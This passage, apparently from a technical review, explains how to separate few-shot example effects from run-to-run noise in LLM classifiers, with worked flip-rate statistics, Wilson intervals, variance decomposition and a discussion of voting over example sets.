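P(at least one change over six runs)   = 1 - p^6 - (1 - p)^6
```

For GPT-5.5, two identical runs differed on 9.1% of the portraits. If this noise were spread evenly across the portraits, six identical runs would give a flip rate of about 25%. If it all came from portraits on which the model was evenly split, the rate would be about 18%. GPT-5.5's flip rate with new examples was 31.0%, so noise could account for more than half of it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 3% to 4%, and the flip rate with new examples was 14.8%.

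The control ran 15 days after the original test. If a company had updated its model in the meantime, the measured noise would be too high. Kim and colleagues also didn't run this control for any of the July models, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-5.6 Terra's 36.7% comes from the examples.

Differences in hardware and in how a server groups requests can slightly alter a model's calculations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 0, a small shift changes the answer only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Reasoning can make this worse, since one different token early on can lead to a different line of argument, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out.

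Some models also ignore or reject the temperature setting. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 doesn't let users choose it. If that also applies to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, some of their noise comes from random sampling.

Newer models differ just as much in this respect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gave three OpenAI models the same multiple-choice exam questions twice. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Terra 6.2% and GPT-6 Luna 16.8%. When the answer options were put in a different order, the models changed 1.6%, 6.7% and 21.0% of their answers, respectively. Without the repeated prompt, all of these changes would have looked like an effect of the order, but only GPT-6 Luna changed significantly more answers with the new order than with the repeated prompt.

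### Alzheimer's disease from brain measurements

Zou, Guo and Xi (2026), in *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification*, used two models, DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) and Qwen3 8B (8 billion), to classify people as having Alzheimer's disease or being healthy. Each prompt contained the person's age, sex and the volumes of 36 brain regions, taken from a scan. They ran five trials with each number of examples (0, 2, 6 and 20), drawing new examples for every trial and keeping the two classes balanced.

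The standard deviation of F1 across trials averaged 0.018 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.050 for Qwen3. Qwen3's highest was 0.108, with six examples and one of the four ways of measuring the brain regions. Zou and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more stable and that users should expect F1 to vary by 3% to 8% depending on the examples.

The trials without examples cast doubt on the second conclusion. They had no examples to vary, yet DeepSeek-V3's standard deviation still averaged 0.014. The overall average was 0.018, so the trials with examples must have averaged about 0.019. Most of the variation could therefore be noise, especially since the researchers used the models' default settings, which allow some randomness. Repeating each prompt with the same examples would have shown whether it was.

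Comparing two models from different developers also can't show that size made the difference. In the portrait study, GPT-5.4 mini was steadier than the larger GPT-5.4, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 6.8.

The test set had only 81 people, 21 of them with the disease, so each person accounts for 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Zou and colleagues suggest that pooling the five trials gives 405 cases and confidence intervals about half as wide, but all five trials test the same 81 people. More trials give a better estimate of how the models do on these people, but not of how they would do on other patients.

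### How to measure consistency

To separate the effect of the examples from random variation between runs, a test needs several sets of examples and several runs of each set. *TraceLLM* (2026) ran five random sets of examples five times each on the task of finding links between software requirements and other project documents. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets did worse than a prompt without examples. *Brittlebench* (2026), which varied the wording of prompts, ran each item only once per wording and acknowledges that its measured effect of wording may include random variation.

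For a classifier, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Set aside a pool of labelled examples that never appear among the test items, so that every run judges the same items.
2. Draw at least five sets of examples of the same size, with the same mix of labels.
3. Run every prompt at least twice, mixing the repeats with the other runs so that an update to the model affects both equally.
4. Record the answer to every item, including parse failures.
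5. Report the average and range of accuracy or macro F1, the share of answers that change between two identical prompts, and the share that change between two sets of examples.

The flip rate over all runs is also useful, but it should be reported with the number of runs, because it can only rise as runs are added. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) also calculates the average share of prompts that change an item's answer, which doesn't have this problem.

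Every rate needs a confidence interval. The noise figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rests on three changed answers out of 198, and the usual approximation for the interval works badly with such small counts. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small compressed models, uses the Wilson interval for its flip rates. For a share p of n items and a confidence level of 95% (z = 1.96), it is:

```
centre     = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
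half-width = z * sqrt(p(1 - p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

This puts the noise at 0.5% to 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.8% to 13.9% for GPT-5.5. With new examples, 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed, which is above its noise range, and 11.4% of GPT-5.5's changed, which is within its range. The new examples may therefore have had no effect on GPT-5.5.

Repeated runs can't replace a larger test set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which items are in the test and a part that comes from random differences between runs. With n items and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

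```
(item variance + run variance / K) / n
```

More runs shrink only the second term. In the code-writing tests of *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, so even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 3% to 23%.

Showing that two sets of examples are equally good takes many more items than most studies use. Singh gives a formula for the number needed to show that two accuracies differ by less than a margin m. It assumes that they are truly equal and that the test should succeed 80% of the time:

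```
n = 6.18 * d / m²
```

Here d is the share of items that only one of the two gets right. In a two-class task, this is the share of changed answers. With a margin of two points, the portrait results imply about 1,050 items for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,760 for GPT-5.5.

### Voting over several sets of examples

A user can also run a classifier with several sets of examples and take the most common answer. This helps with items the model usually gets right. If it is right with 70% of example sets, a vote over five independent sets is right 84% of the time. But if it is right with only 40%, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases.

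It can't correct a mistake the model makes with nearly every set of examples, such as Claude Opus 4.8's tendency to label real photographs as AI-made. Ok and colleagues saw the same problem when they combined each model's probabilities for one order of the answer options with those for the reverse order. On average across open models and tests with at least three options, accuracy rose 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose 6.2 points.

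With many classes, the votes may spread over several labels. *Mind Your Format* (2024) combined results from different prompt layouts and found that simple voting did poorly on tasks with many classes. Combining the label probabilities from four or five layouts worked better, and adding more layouts helped little. Even many votes may not give a stable answer to a hard question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered the same prompts in two batches of 50 samples. The most common answer differed between the batches for 40% of the pairs on a multiple-choice science test and for 82% on mathematics problems with open answers.

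Five votes take about five times as much computation as one answer if the prompts are equally long. Dividing a long list of examples into groups and giving the model one group at a time can limit the extra computation. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that this can work better than a single prompt with all the examples.

A cheaper use of repeated runs is to send a person only the items with conflicting answers. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mostly where a model's top two options had similar probabilities, so disagreement between runs is a good sign that the options were close. But a reviewer who sees only those items will miss every mistake the model makes in all the runs. Finding those mistakes requires a labelled sample that also includes items on which all the runs agreed.
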